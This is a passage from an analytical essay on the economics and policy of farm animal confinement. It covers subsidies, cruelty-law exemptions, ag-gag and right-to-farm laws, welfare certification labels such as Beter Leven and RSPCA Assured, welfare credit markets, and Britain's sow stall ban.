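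People may also think differently as citizens and as shoppers. Harvey and Hubbard describe a voter who believes that protecting animals is the government's job and sees no reason to pay extra in a shop. Vegans, who buy no eggs, can also vote against cages. A single vote is very unlikely to decide a referendum, so people can express a moral view by voting yes with almost no effect on what they can expect to pay. A referendum result is therefore good evidence of what people think is right, but much weaker evidence of what they would pay.

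In *Why don't we vote like we shop*, Lusk repeats a colleague's description of Proposition 2 as an "unfunded mandate", because voters required farmers to adopt methods that shoppers had been unwilling to pay for. The description is accurate for a farmer who must compete with caged eggs from another state. It is less accurate if the law covers every seller, since prices can then rise and shoppers pay the added costs.

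Harvey and Hubbard warn that a gap between votes and purchases does not by itself prove a market failure. Ventin (2020), in *Valuing Farm Animal Welfare in a Market Economy*, would base policy on the public's values instead of on how well it satisfies preferences. He thinks the government should protect animals directly when almost everyone opposes a practice, and that measures to correct externalities may be justified when large groups oppose it, as with the cages in California. He would leave the matter to shoppers when the market already largely reflects public opinion. That would do little for animals whose suffering few people know about, such as the hungry parents of broilers.

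## Market outcome or product of public policy

Governments pay farmers large sums and exempt most of them from the laws that protect other animals. Farms might therefore confine fewer animals in a free market. The test is whether they would still confine animals on anything like the present scale if governments withdrew their support.

Support can mean money, an exemption from cruelty law, or protection from lawsuits and hidden cameras. The scale of confinement also has two parts:

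confined animals = animals farmed × share kept in confinement

A subsidy that makes chicken cheaper raises the number of animals farmed. It raises the share kept in confinement only if it helps confinement farms more than others. Cruelty law, if it applied to farms, would mainly change how they keep their animals.

### What governments give

Farm support across 56 countries reached a record of more than $950 billion in 2025, nearly 15 percent above 2023, according to the OECD's *Agricultural Policy Monitoring and Evaluation 2026* (2026). The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, calculates this total every year. The total covers crops as well as animals, and includes irrigation, research and food aid.

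The OECD's *Overview of agricultural policies and support* (2025) reports that agricultural support averaged $842 billion a year from 2022 to 2024. About $624 billion of this went to individual producers. China accounted for 44 percent of the producer support, the European Union for 16 percent and the United States for 6 percent.

More than half of the producers' money, $334 billion, came from market price support, which is the extra that farmers earn when tariffs and similar policies hold domestic prices above world prices. The OECD expresses it as a share of what farmers receive for a product:

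price support = (domestic price − world price) / domestic price

If a tariff doubles the price of chicken, price support makes up 50 percent of the new price. Shoppers pay for that support and buy less chicken as a result. Other governments, mainly India's and Argentina's, hold farm prices down, which cost producers $179 billion a year. Across all the countries, policy made farm products 3.2 percent more expensive for consumers. Much of the $842 billion makes food more expensive, so it is a poor explanation for cheap meat.

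*Public policies and vested interests preserve the animal farming status quo* (Vallone and Lambin, 2023) estimates that government spending on livestock and feed between 2014 and 2020 was $33.6 billion a year in the European Union and $10.7 billion a year in the United States. This was 52 percent of the EU's farm budget. In the United States it was 11 percent of Farm Bill spending, or 46 percent excluding food assistance, which makes up most of the bill.

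Researchers at Leiden University found a higher share for Europe, where more than 80 percent of the EU's farm subsidies supported animal products in 2013, according to the university's *How EU farm subsidies favour high-emission animal products* (2024). Of all the subsidies, 38 percent went to animals directly and 44 percent to growing their feed, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *Analysis of 2013 data estimates that most CAP funds go to emissions-intensive* (2024). Livestock produces about 40 percent of the value added in EU farming, according to the European Commission's *EU strategy on livestock* (2026). The direct payments are therefore roughly proportional to the sector's size, and the case that EU subsidies favour animal farming depends on counting the feed.

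### How far subsidies lower prices

Vallone and Lambin put 2019 retail sales of meat, milk and dairy products at $234 billion in the United States and $328 billion in the European Union. As a rough ceiling, if every dollar of support saved shoppers a dollar, ending it would raise prices by about 5 percent in the United States and 10 percent in the European Union.

The real effect must be smaller. Most EU payments don't depend on what a farmer produces or how much, so they give him little reason to raise more pigs, and he may keep the money even if he sells the ones he has. American payments more often depend on the crop or the number of animals, but landowners capture a large part through higher rents, perhaps half on one estimate, and only about a fifth reaches consumers.

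Agricultural economists who model the removal of subsidies find small changes in prices. According to Agri-Pulse, Lusk calculated that ending American crop insurance subsidies would raise the price of corn, the main animal feed, by nearly 5 percent. Egg prices would rise the most of any food, by 1 percent. Ritchie concludes in *Do subsidies make meat much cheaper?* that meat prices would rise by cents to tens of cents if subsidies ended. Even Sentient Media, an outlet critical of factory farming, accepts that subsidies probably lower meat prices very little, if at all.

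Some economists find that American farm policy has raised food prices overall. Choices (2010), an agricultural economics magazine, reported that the policy had subsidised producers while making consumers pay more than world prices. UC Davis' *Farm Subsidies Don't Make Americans Fat* describes research by Julian Alston and his colleagues that reached a similar result. Import barriers raise the prices of sugar and dairy products, and the requirement that fuel contain ethanol raises the price of corn used as chicken feed.

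A small change in price can still affect many animals. If the price of chicken rose by 1 percent and Americans bought 0.6 percent less of it, about 55 million fewer broilers would be slaughtered each year. More than 99 percent of the current total of over 9 billion would still be raised and slaughtered.

The price of feed gives critics of the industry a better argument. By one estimate, large American pig farms bought feed between 1997 and 2005 for 26 percent less than it cost to grow, which cut their operating costs by about 15 percent. Smaller farmers who grew their own grain did not get this saving. But farm prices can stay below full cost for long periods without any subsidy, as egg prices did in early 2026. An estimate from 2005 suggests that American subsidies had lowered the world corn price by about 9.5 percent, which would explain only part of the discount on pig feed. The subsidies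 probably helped farms that bought feed displace mixed farms that grew their own, and helped feedlots compete with grazing.

### Dearer feed and the cage

Cheap feed is a weaker explanation for cages and crates, because it also lowers the cost of keeping hens in aviaries. The table takes farm costs from Matthews and Sumner, Schulz and Hadrich, and Aviagen's breed figures, and raises the price of feed by 10 percent.

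| Comparison | Extra cost of the less intensive method now | Extra cost if feed is 10% dearer |
|---|---|---|
| Aviary instead of cages, per dozen eggs | 24.3 cents | 24.4 cents |
| Group pens instead of stalls, per weaned pig | $7.86 | $8.08 |
| Ranger Classic instead of Ross 308, per kg of live bird (feed only) | 9.5 cents | 10.4 cents |

*The first two rows count only the feed listed separately in each budget.*

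In every case, higher feed prices make the less intensive method slightly less competitive, because animals raised that way eat more for the same output. Removing feed subsidies would therefore slightly reduce the number of animals and might increase the share kept in close confinement. Beef is the likely exception, since cattle can eat grass instead.

Subsidies for buildings could work differently, because the building is the aviary's largest extra cost. Low-interest government loans for any new barn would help farmers replace labour with equipment, but a government can also attach conditions to its support. Switzerland pays farmers for each animal kept in housing with a certain amount of space for free movement. Few governments do anything similar. In the OECD's figures, 5 percent of producer support carries environmental conditions that go beyond the law, and about 1 percent carries other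 voluntary conditions, including those on animal welfare.

Comparisons between rich countries also suggest that subsidies aren't the main cause of confinement. Vallone and Lambin find that public spending on livestock and feed equals 16 percent of farming's value added in the European Union and 6 percent in the United States, yet European hens and sows have more legal protection. Switzerland is among the countries that support farmers most, at 40 to 49 percent of farm receipts, according to the OECD's *Developments in agricultural policies and support by country* (2025), and it got rid of battery cages twenty years before the EU. Voters in these countries may want to protect both farmers and animals, so the comparison doesn't prove that subsidies improve animal welfare.

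### New Zealand, Brazil and China

New Zealand comes closest to an experiment because its government abolished nearly all farm subsidies within a few years, starting in 1984. Support has since been the lowest in the OECD, averaging 0.7 percent of farm receipts in 2018 to 2020, according to the OECD's *Agricultural Policy Monitoring and Evaluation 2021*. Almost all farm prices match world prices.

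Confinement continued in New Zealand after the subsidies ended. Most hens still lived in battery cages more than twenty-five years after the reform, and pig farmers used sow stalls until the law stopped them in 2015. Egg farmers, however, kept a form of protection that sheep farmers lost. New Zealand has no import health standard for table eggs or uncooked chicken, so nobody can import them, and the OECD finds that this keeps their prices above the world level. Pork had no such protection, so the sow stalls are better evidence that confinement can continue without subsidies. New Zealand's sheep and dairy cattle live mostly on pasture, but they did before 1984 too, because grass grows there for most of the year.

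Brazil, the world's largest chicken exporter, uses almost no price support. Its integrators raise birds in large sheds under contract, much as American companies do. The state did help the industry grow, since Brazil offers farmers subsidised credit and its state development bank helped finance the expansion of the meat company JBS. In the United States, the types of support the OECD considers most likely to distort production amount to less than 1 percent of farm receipts. The main federal programmes pay for crops, and broiler companies get little directly. More than 99.9 percent of American broilers nevertheless live on farms above the industrial threshold. In his interview with Patel, Bollard said chicken is cheap because the birds turn cheap grain into meat efficiently and producers have removed everything else that costs money, including comfort. He did not mention subsidies in this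 explanation.

Government policy has contributed heavily to industrial animal farming in China. Farm support rose from just over 5 percent of the value of production at the start of the century to 13.3 percent in 2022–2024, according to Tridge's *The aid to farmers in China has reached the level of the* (2025). From 2007, after disease and a jump in pork prices, the government paid farmers to keep sows and helped to fund large standardised farms. Environmental rules then closed many small ones. When African swine fever destroyed much of the herd in 2018 and 2019, officials offered credit and land for rebuilding and allowed multi-storey pig farms, including one with 26 floors that a company in Hubei has since built.

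The Chinese government still manages the industry. Its main policy document for 2025 offers support to pig producers but calls for closer control of supply. The US Department of Agriculture thinks this control could concentrate the industry further (DairyReporter, *What's in for dairy producers in China's ag policy?*, 2025). Chinese pig farming would probably have industrialised anyway as wages and demand for pork rose, since private companies did much of the building. Without the state, the change would have been slower, and perhaps more small farms would have survived.

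### Costs that farms leave to others

A government can also help an industry by not charging it for the damage it does. *European Markets for Cultured Meat* lists water and air pollution, soil acidification and greenhouse gases among the effects of European livestock farming, and calls animal farming a major driver of antibiotic resistance and of infections that pass from animals to people. If farms had to pay for these harms, meat would cost more and people would eat less of it.

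Not all such charges would help animals. Producing a kilogram of chicken emits perhaps 10 kilograms of greenhouse gases (measured as carbon dioxide), and a kilogram of beef often more than 60. A tax of $100 a tonne would add about $1 to the price of a kilogram of chicken and $6 to a kilogram of beef. Some shoppers would switch from beef to chicken, and it takes more than a hundred chickens to replace the meat from one steer. The tax would also raise the price of slower-growing chickens more than that of other chickens, because they eat more. Denmark has legislated a tax on livestock emissions that will rise over time, which may provide evidence on these effects.

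Charges for manure and disease would fall more heavily on confinement. A barn with 50,000 animals produces more manure than the land around it can absorb, and an infection that enters the barn can spread to all of them. In the United States, taxpayers share that risk because the government compensates owners for flocks it orders killed during bird flu outbreaks. If farmers had to insure the whole loss themselves, they would build their barns somewhat differently, to a degree that depends on the cost of the insurance.

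### What cruelty law leaves out

Under most American states' animal cruelty laws, it is a crime to cause an animal unnecessary suffering. A person who kept a dog for four months in a crate too narrow to turn around in would risk prosecution, but an exemption for farming usually protects a pig farmer who does the same to a sow.

By 1999, thirty states had exempted "accepted", "common", "customary" or "normal" farming practices from their cruelty laws, according to figures quoted in *To What Extent Does Wealth Maximization Benefit Farmed Animals?* (Evans, 2006). Without the exemption, a prosecutor would try to show that a crate causes unnecessary suffering, but with it, the farmer need only show that other farmers use crates too. A painful practice therefore becomes safer in law as it becomes more common. An unusual act, such as beating a pig with a pipe, remains a crime. Some states also exclude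 poultry, and therefore most farm animals, from their cruelty laws altogether.

Federal law fills few of these gaps. The Animal Welfare Act, which regulates laboratories, dealers and exhibitors, excludes animals raised for food. The Humane Methods of Slaughter Act requires slaughterhouses to stun cattle, pigs and sheep before killing them, but the US Department of Agriculture does not apply it to chickens or turkeys. The Twenty-Eight Hour Law limits how long animals may travel without food, water and rest, but the department does not apply it to birds either. None of these laws regulates how animals live on the farm.

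Repealing the exemptions would not automatically end confinement. In 2008 New Jersey's highest court struck down a state regulation that had treated every "routine husbandry practice" as humane. The judges objected that the phrase let the industry and its teachers set the standard. But they upheld the rules allowing gestation crates because they thought officials had enough evidence to permit the crates. To end their use, legislators would have had to ban them or define cruelty in a way that clearly covered them.

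### Neighbours and cameras

Nuisance law ordinarily lets people sue when smell, noise or flies from a neighbouring property unreasonably interfere with the use of their homes. All fifty US states now have right-to-farm laws that restrict such suits against farms. Usually, a farm that was lawful when it started and has operated for about a year cannot become a nuisance because houses are later built nearby. This seems fair to a farmer whose new neighbours knew what they were moving next to. Some states also protect farms that expand or switch from crops to pigs, which leaves people who lived there before the change without a legal remedy.

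In 2018, juries in North Carolina awarded more than $500 million to neighbours of pig farms supplying Smithfield, a pork company. A state cap on punitive damages cut the sum to less than $100 million, and the legislature changed the right-to-farm law to make further suits harder. Nuisance suits compensate people, not pigs, but they make it more expensive to keep thousands of animals in one place. By limiting these suits, a state in effect lets farms pollute their neighbours' air without paying for it.

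Anti-filming laws, which opponents call "ag-gag" laws, protect farms from exposure. Some make it a crime to film on a farm without the owner's consent, and others make it a crime to get a job there under false pretences. Idaho passed one in 2014 after an animal protection group released a video of workers beating cows at a dairy. Four years later, a federal appeals court struck down the law's ban on filming as a violation of free speech, but upheld its ban on lying to get a farm job with intent to harm the owner. Courts have also rejected all or part of such laws in Utah, Kansas, Iowa and North Carolina.

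Shoppers and voters who care about hens rely on people who have seen inside the sheds to learn how the birds are kept. An anti-filming law may keep the public from learning enough to object to cages, even though it does not lower the cost of a cage.

### The European minimum

A 1998 European Union directive sets minimum standards for all farm animals, and further rules apply to hens, pigs, calves and broilers. Under these rules, a farmer can't defend using battery cages by showing that his neighbours use them too. Bollard told Patel that basic EU standards affect billions of animals a year.

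The standards still allow a good deal of crowding. The basic limit for broilers is 33 kilograms per square metre, but farms that meet extra conditions may go up to 42, above the 39.4 at which Bokkers and his colleagues thought crowding suppresses normal behaviour. No specific directive covers turkeys, dairy cows or farmed fish. EU law forbids farmers to cut off pigs' tails routinely, yet farmers still do this to most European pigs.

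A poorly enforced standard can have nearly the same effect as an exemption. General cruelty law and rules inherited from the EU protect farm animals in England, but inspectors visited fewer than 2.5 percent of farms in 2024, according to Animal Law Foundation figures quoted by Hung. Nineteen percent of the inspected farms had broken welfare laws, and fewer than 1 percent of violations led to prosecution. Inspectors may choose farms they already suspect, so violations could be less common on other farms.

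### Who asks for these laws

Evans cites the American judge Richard Posner's remark that animals are neither voters nor economic actors. He also cites survey findings that more than four fifths of Americans want effective laws to protect farm animals from cruelty. Legislators have nonetheless passed exemptions that few of those people would want.

The usual explanation in political economy is that the costs of farm policy are spread across many people while the benefits go to a few. The $10.7 billion a year that Vallone and Lambin count comes to about $40 per American adult, which is too little for most people to organise against, but a feed or livestock company may gain enough to justify employing a lobbyist in Washington. Lusk makes a similar point about crop insurance, where taxpayers are the only large group that loses, and their losses are hard to see. Much the same applies to cruelty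 law, since many voters care a little about hens, but cage rules determine whether an egg company's buildings are worth anything.

Vallone and Lambin find that American trade bodies and non-profit groups spent about $30 million lobbying for livestock and feed between 2014 and 2020, compared with $0.2 million for plant-based and cultivated alternatives. In the European Union, the figures were $18 million and $5 million. These sums are small compared with the support the industry receives, and they don't show that lobbying secured that support. Farmers also have influence because rural voters and legislators sympathise with them.

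The industry asks for protection from competitors as well as money. American legislators have repeatedly introduced a bill to stop plant-based products from using dairy names, and in 2017 the EU's highest court confirmed that most may not be sold as milk or cheese. By the time Bollard spoke to Patel, seven American states had banned cultivated meat, which is grown from animal cells. American pork producers have sought a federal law, the Save Our Bacon Act, to override state rules on animal housing.

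Vallone and Lambin report that public spending on animal products was about 800 times public spending on the alternatives in the United States and 1,200 times in the European Union. Part of that gap exists because the animal products industry is much larger, but even per dollar of retail sales, animal products received about 15 times as much in the United States and 18 times as much in the European Union. This large advantage for an established industry over a new one may matter more in the long run than the few cents that subsidies take off the price of meat today.

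### Whether an exemption is an intervention

An anti-filming law is plainly an intervention, since it creates a crime. A right-to-farm law is one too, because it takes away a remedy neighbours used to have. The exemption of customary farming from cruelty law is harder to classify. A defender of free markets could say that the exemption leaves farmers alone, and that applying cruelty law to them would be the real intervention.

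The answer depends on what one compares the exemption with. In a state with no cruelty laws, farmers could cage hens as they liked, and nobody would call the cages a government programme. If that state then passed a law protecting only dogs and cats, the hens would be no worse off than before. Compared with having no cruelty laws, then, the exemption leaves the market unchanged.

But many state cruelty laws originally applied to any animal. Legislators who later exempted farming allowed one industry to do what remained a crime for everyone else. Few people would say a state was leaving the market alone if it exempted a single industry from its assault laws. The state also enforces the farmer's ownership of the animals, so someone who takes a sick hen from a shed to a vet can face a theft charge.

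The timing suggests that the exemptions did more to protect confinement than to create it. Many states added theirs in the 1980s and 1990s, when most chickens had already been indoors for decades. Prosecutors had seldom used the older laws against ordinary farming. The exemptions may still have prevented courts from declaring crates cruel since then.

If the government withdrew from the market by ending subsidies, most cages would remain. Applying cruelty law to farms could remove many of them, but only by restricting what farmers may do with animals they own. Blaming the government for the cages therefore mostly means blaming it for allowing them, and the remedy would be more regulation of the market.

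## Welfare labels and certification

Animal welfare is a credence good, meaning shoppers can't check it even after eating the food. A seller of eggs from caged hens can therefore put a picture of a meadow on the box, and shoppers who suspect this have little reason to pay extra for any seller's eggs.

A certification scheme is meant to let people pay for better animal welfare. The scheme's owner writes a standard, such as a minimum floor area per pig, and auditors check that farms meet it. Slaughterhouses and packers keep certified products separate. A label on the package lets the shop charge a premium, and enough of that premium has to reach the farmer to cover the extra cost.

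The checks have to continue after the farm, or a processor could buy a little certified pork and put the label on all its pork. The Dutch label Beter Leven ("better life") certifies every company in the chain from farm to shop, according to Control Union's *Beter Leven Keurmerk*. It certified the food company Peka Kroef to use one-star pork and three-star dairy products after an inspection firm visited the company in November 2025 (Beter Leven keurmerk, 2026). Keeping certified products separate is expensive for small volumes. A slaughterhouse may also pay extra for a whole pig when shoppers will pay extra only for the chops.

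### How weak labels drive out strong ones

A mark is worth little if shoppers can't tell a demanding standard from a lax one. Suppose that a strong label adds 24 cents to the cost of a dozen eggs, roughly the cost of an aviary, and a weak one adds 4 cents. Shoppers would pay 40 cents extra for the strong standard and 5 cents for the weak one, but the two marks look alike to them. If *s* is the share of labelled eggs that meet the strong standard, they will pay for the average:

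premium in cents = 40s + 5(1 − s)

When half the labelled eggs meet the strong standard, the premium is 22.5 cents a dozen. Farmers with the strong label lose 1.5 cents a dozen and those with the weak one gain 18.5, so farms leave the strong scheme. As they leave, the average standard of labelled eggs drops and the premium falls towards 5 cents. Eventually only the weak label survives, although shoppers would have paid a premium of 40 cents for the strong standard, which cost 24 cents to meet. The economist George Akerlof described this process in 1970, using the market for second-hand cars.

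The American egg industry once labeled cartons of eggs from caged hens "Animal Care Certified". After complaints that this misled shoppers, it changed the label in 2005 to "United Egg Producers Certified". The new label doesn't mention animal care, but a shopper who doesn't know the standard could still think it means the hens were treated well.

Weak labels can also do some good. Milieu Centraal (2025), a Dutch organisation that advises consumers, thinks labels can start competition to raise standards by making shoppers more critical of established brands. A label that is cheap to meet may also draw in farms that would never attempt an expensive one. This can lead to further improvement only if shoppers can see that higher levels exist.

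### Beter Leven's three stars

Beter Leven, the label of the Dutch Society for the Protection of Animals, grades welfare standards from one to three stars. A one-star fattening pig gets about one square metre of floor, compared with the 0.8 that Dutch law requires. Two stars add access to the outdoors, and three are close to organic standards. In a poll by Milieu Centraal, 87 percent of respondents recognised the three-star mark. Spending figures in Logatcheva and Herceglić's *Monitor Duurzaam Voedsel 2024* show that far fewer people buy it.

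| Beter Leven level | Spending in 2023 (€ million) | Spending in 2024 (€ million) | Share of 2024 total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One star | 4,382 | 4,590 | 86% |
| Two stars | 456 | 448 | 8% |
| Three stars | 275 | 306 | 6% |

Dutch consumers spent almost €5.7 billion on products with the label in 2025, according to Wageningen University & Research's *Spending on sustainable food rises, share unchanged* (2026). That is more than they spent on any other sustainability label.

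Supermarkets account for much of this success. Logatcheva and Herceglić report that in 2023 most chains were aiming for all their poultry meat to have at least one star, and that they reached this goal in 2024. Most also sell hardly any pork without a star. In 2025, meat with some kind of sustainability label made up 65 percent of meat sales by value in supermarkets other than Aldi and Lidl, according to Circana's *Ontwikkeling van de Keurmerken in het Nederlandse supermarktlandschap*. Across all the channels that Logatcheva and Herceglić measured, including restaurants and canteens, the share was 46 percent in 2024.

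Logatcheva told Wageningen University & Research that labelled food has spread most when shops and their suppliers converted a whole product category. Shoppers who have never thought about chicken welfare then buy chicken with a one-star welfare label because the shop sells nothing cheaper. The label's spread therefore seems to depend more on supermarkets' purchasing rules than on shoppers' choices.

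*Agro-Nutri Monitor 2025* (Bunte, Oosterkamp and colleagues, 2025) found that Dutch consumers pay little or no premium for food with a sustainability label other than organic, because supermarkets treat these labels as their new minimum standard. In the United States, by contrast, shops often charge a premium for cage-free eggs that is several times the extra cost of producing them on the farm.

Dutch pig farmers receive a supplement for one-star pigs under agreements with their buyers. Bunte, in *Resultaten Agro-Nutri Monitor 2025*, reports that 43 percent of one-star pig farms made a loss in 2021–2023, compared with 65 percent of farms with no label. Farms that join may already have been better run, so the label may not explain the difference. About half of the labelled pig farmers surveyed said the supplement covered all their extra costs. Supermarkets earned a net margin of 6 percent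 on pork with a non-organic label, compared with 10 percent on ordinary pork.

Organic pork depends much more on individual shoppers, who must pay a substantial premium. It has less than 1 percent of the Dutch pork market, and supermarkets lose money on it. The Dutch system has therefore improved welfare modestly for a very large number of animals and greatly for few.

### A compulsory label that has not started

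The Dutch Beter Leven label appears only on products that exceed the legal minimum. A German law of 2023 would make sellers label products that only meet the minimum as well. The German label has five levels, from "Stall" (barn), which meets only the legal minimum, to "Bio" (organic). The second level requires only 12.5 percent more space than the minimum. Compulsory labelling counters misleading pictures of meadows on packaging, since a producer who offers nothing extra has to state that on the package.

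Germany's mandatory animal husbandry label has yet to take effect. It was due to begin with pork in supermarkets in August 2025. In November 2026 the German parliament voted to postpone it for the third time, from 1 January to 1 October 2027, as Knauth (2026) reports in *Staatliches Tierhaltungslogo erneut verschoben*. The governing parties want time to extend the label to restaurants and foreign meat, which the present law leaves out, because they worry that German farmers will otherwise be at a disadvantage. But the European Commission considers the plan for foreign meat contrary to EU law, according to taz's *EU-Kommission stellt deutsches Tierhaltungslogo infrage* (2026). A coalition legislator said the Commission had already suggested ways around the problem. The German Farmers' Association has lost patience and wants to abolish the label.

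German shoppers already get much of the information from a voluntary label that supermarket chains have run since 2019. It now uses the same five levels as the mandatory state label and covers beef and poultry as well as pork. The law firm CMS notes in its guide, *Verbindliche Haltungskennzeichnung*, that the voluntary label appears only in participating shops.

The German Animal Welfare Federation objects that the state label informs shoppers without improving anything for the animals. This is true of the label alone, because a pig at the lowest level lives as it did before. The label could help only if shoppers began to avoid meat from that level or supermarkets stopped selling it. The label also covers only the fattening period, so a pig with a high rating may have been born to a sow in a farrowing crate.

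### What inspectors find

RSPCA Assured is a British certification scheme owned by the RSPCA, an animal charity. A member has to meet 760 standards on average. For example, a broiler shed may hold no more than 30 kilograms of bird per square metre, while English law allows 39. An assessor visits once a year and may also come unannounced. According to RSPCA Assured's guide to assessments, an existing member that breaks a standard has 28 days to send evidence that it has fixed the problem, which can be as simple as a photo or an invoice. An independent body then decides whether to renew the certificate for twelve months.

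In 2024 activists from the group Animal Rising secretly filmed farms, many of them in the scheme. The Independent reported that they alleged breaches of the law on around 40 farms, including overcrowding and, in some cases, physical abuse by workers. Eight of the farms were not members. The scheme expelled two members and sanctioned five others, according to The Scottish Farmer.

The RSPCA then hired the auditing firm Crowe to review the scheme. Crowe's *RSPCA Assured* describes unannounced visits to a random sample of 225 sites. Inspectors could fully assess 200 of them and found 294 breaches of the standards, mostly minor or administrative. Half the farms had none, and 93 percent had fewer than five. The most common problems included too few straw bales for poultry, wet litter, and poor access to the range for laying hens. The two worst sites were a hen farm with 14 breaches and a salmon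 farm with 16. Crowe concluded that the scheme was working effectively.

These results are good evidence that most members follow most of the rules, but weaker evidence about abuse. Workers behave differently when an inspector is present, and Crowe did not visit the farms that the activists had filmed. The scheme's own assessors made about half the visits without an outside auditor, although they found about as many breaches as the outside auditors did. Activists choose where to film and which footage to release, so their videos can't show how common abuse is.

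Inspectors are also more likely to find problems if they visit more often. If something is wrong on a farm one day in ten, a single surprise visit has a 10 percent chance of catching it, and four visits on unrelated days have a 34 percent chance. The Grocer reported after the review that RSPCA Assured would increase its visits from one a year to as many as four.

Crowe's review suggests that the scheme covers mostly fish. About 22.5 million animals were on the farms at the time of the visits, and some 18 million of them were salmon or trout. The RSPCA wants at least 36 percent of farmed animals to have better lives by 2030.

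### Claims that nobody checks on the farm

Some welfare labels on American meat come from independent schemes that audit farms, while others are claims written by the producers. The US Department of Agriculture has to approve a phrase such as "humanely raised" before it appears on meat, but officials rely on documents from the company and don't visit the farm. The company can largely decide what the phrase means, as long as the label explains it. In 2023 the Animal Welfare Institute, an American charity, reviewed the department's files on dozens of claims about animals and the environment and judged the evidence insufficient or missing for about 85 percent of them.

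Laboratory tests can check a few such claims. When the department tested cattle to be sold as "raised without antibiotics", it found antibiotic residues in about 20 percent of samples. In 2024 it responded with new guidance that strongly encouraged companies to use independent certifiers but did not require them to. False claims about welfare are harder to catch because testing meat cannot show how much room an animal had.

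A claim can also be true and still mislead. Chicken breasts may be labeled "cage-free," but nearly all American broilers live loose in crowded sheds. The label "no added hormones" applies to every chicken, since federal rules forbid hormones in poultry. Farmers who have paid for slower-growing birds and more space must compete for shoppers' attention with products that carry these labels.

### What shoppers believe and what they buy

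Many shoppers overestimate what labels guarantee. Most Americans in a 2014 Consumer Reports survey thought that "natural" meat came from animals raised without growth hormones. The official definition covers only artificial ingredients and processing, not how the animal lived. The German label may cause similar confusion. The charity Vier Pfoten calls the names of the label's levels meaningless and wants shoppers to be able to see the standards behind them.

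Timoshanko's *Limitations of the Market-Based Approach to the Regulation of Farm Animal Welfare* cites older surveys in which 75 percent of respondents in the European Union and 52 percent in the United States thought they could influence animals' conditions by buying welfare-friendly products. British egg sales give this belief some support, since free-range eggs made up 52 percent of the eggs sold in shops by 2014. Timoshanko nonetheless argues that market, political and social obstacles stop Australians from expressing their concern for animals through what they buy, and that the government therefore has to regulate. At the end of 2012, about half of Australia's hens still lived in cages.

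Sales are a stricter test than surveys of whether people will pay for animal welfare. In a 2023 Eurobarometer poll, about 60 percent of Europeans said they would pay more for food from farms that treat animals well. A few years earlier, Ulrich Enneking, a marketing researcher in Osnabrück, had studied what German shoppers bought in 18 supermarkets that offered ordinary, higher-welfare and organic versions of the same packaged pork. They chose the ordinary version 73 percent of the time, the higher-welfare one 16 percent and the organic one 11 percent. All three versions were on the same shelf, so poor availability can't explain the result.

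These sales were still far larger than those of organic pork in the Netherlands. Shoppers buy higher-welfare pork when it is easy to find and the premium is moderate. But a voluntary label that depends on individual shoppers' choices seems likely to cover only a minority of the animals, and surveys will usually overstate how many.

Even when welfare labels are completely accurate, people's influence through them depends on how much they can spend as well as how much they care. A household that spends an extra €200 a year on organic meat does about twenty times as much for animals as one that can spare €10, even if both care equally. Vegans have no influence through labels because they buy no animal products.

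### Selling welfare separately from meat

Jayson Lusk proposed a market that would let vegans pay too. In *The market for animal welfare* (2011), he suggests that farmers sell "animal well-being units" separately from their meat and eggs, much as a wind farm can sell green certificates separately from its electricity. It could work as follows:

1. Scientists agree on a scale for scoring animals' lives.
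2. An auditor scores a farm.
3. The farm receives credits according to its score and its number of animals.
4. Anyone who cares about animals can buy the credits, including charities and food companies.
5. The farm sells its eggs or meat in the ordinary market at the ordinary price.

Nobody has to keep the eggs apart, and a farmer can earn money for better housing even if no shop nearby would pay a premium. This also solves the slaughterhouse's problem with the chops. Global Food Partners, a consultancy in Singapore, already runs a similar scheme, in which a hotel that can't find cage-free eggs locally can buy credits from a cage-free farm elsewhere.

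Suppose the scale runs from 0 to 10, a caged hen scores 2 and a hen in an aviary scores 6. A farm that moves 50,000 hens from cages to an aviary earns 4 credits per hen each year, or 200,000 credits. At 24.3 cents a dozen and 22 dozen eggs a hen, the aviary costs about $5.35 more per hen each year, so the farmer needs $1.34 a credit to break even. A neighbour could install furnished cages instead for about $1.92 a hen. If a hen in these scores 4, each hen earns 2 credits, and the neighbour would break even at 96 cents a credit. Buyers would choose the neighbour's credits first because they would get more welfare for the same money.

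That result depends on the scores. If the aviary scored 8 instead of 6, its credits would cost 89 cents each and the buyers would choose the aviary. Scientists would have to decide how a nest compares with a lower risk of broken bones, and the industry would stand to gain or lose millions of dollars depending on their answer. The choice of zero point also matters, because if the scheme multiplied score by number of animals, a million caged hens would earn more credits than 100,000 hens with excellent lives.

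Credits could also pay farms for what they would have done anyway. A farm that stopped using cages years ago can sell credits without changing anything. If two out of three credits come from such farms, each real improvement costs the buyer three times the listed price, or about $4 in the aviary example. The scheme could reward only new improvements, but that would be unfair to the farmers who improved early, and others might delay improvements until they could sell credits for them.

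People would have at least as much reason to free-ride with credits as with labels, because someone who buys a credit doesn't get any eggs. In Lusk and Norwood's auction, the average bid to move 1,000 hens out of cages was $57.18 and the median was $2. An aviary for that many hens costs about $5,350 a year more than cages, so covering the difference would take about 94 people paying the average bid every year, or nearly 2,700 paying the median.

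If everyone paid what they thought better conditions for hens were worth, a market in animal welfare credits would raise more money than labels do, and each dollar would achieve more. But in Lusk and Norwood's Proposition 2 example, the market would still raise $50 million a year less than ending cages would cost, because the hens can't buy credits.

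## Bans and corporate pledges that bind every seller

If every farm has to move its hens out of cages, no farm can undersell the others by keeping hens caged. A farmer who already had an aviary loses the premium he used to charge, but he no longer has to find customers willing to pay it, because the price of ordinary eggs rises to cover his costs.

A ban or pledge works only if it covers everyone who sells in the same market. A government can regulate how farms within its borders keep animals or what shops there sell.

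| | Rule on local farms | Rule on local sales |
|---|---|---|
| Local farm selling at home | covered | covered |
| Local farm selling abroad | covered | not covered |
| Foreign farm selling to local shops | not covered | covered |

A country that exports most of its pork can help more of its own pigs by regulating farms, while a place that imports most of its pork has to regulate sales. Sales rules are harder to defend under trade law. In 2014 the World Trade Organization's appeal judges accepted that public moral concern could justify a European ban on seal products, but they objected to its exceptions. That ruling doesn't settle whether a country could refuse eggs from caged hens.

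### Britain's ban on sow stalls

In 1991 Britain passed a ban on keeping sows in stalls or tethers, and gave farmers until the start of 1999 to comply. The ban covered farming but not sales, so British shops could still sell pork from the rest of the European Union, where farms could use stalls until 2013.

The number of pigs in Britain then fell from about 8.1 million in 1998 to about 5 million in 2003. The timing seems to fit the ban, which pig farmers have often blamed, but it also fits several other problems. After the mad cow crisis, the government banned meat and bone meal from animal feed in 1996, which removed a cheap source of protein. Pig prices collapsed across Europe in 1998, and a wasting disease of young pigs spread from 1999. Outbreaks of classical swine fever in 2000 and foot-and-mouth disease in 2001 both stopped exports.

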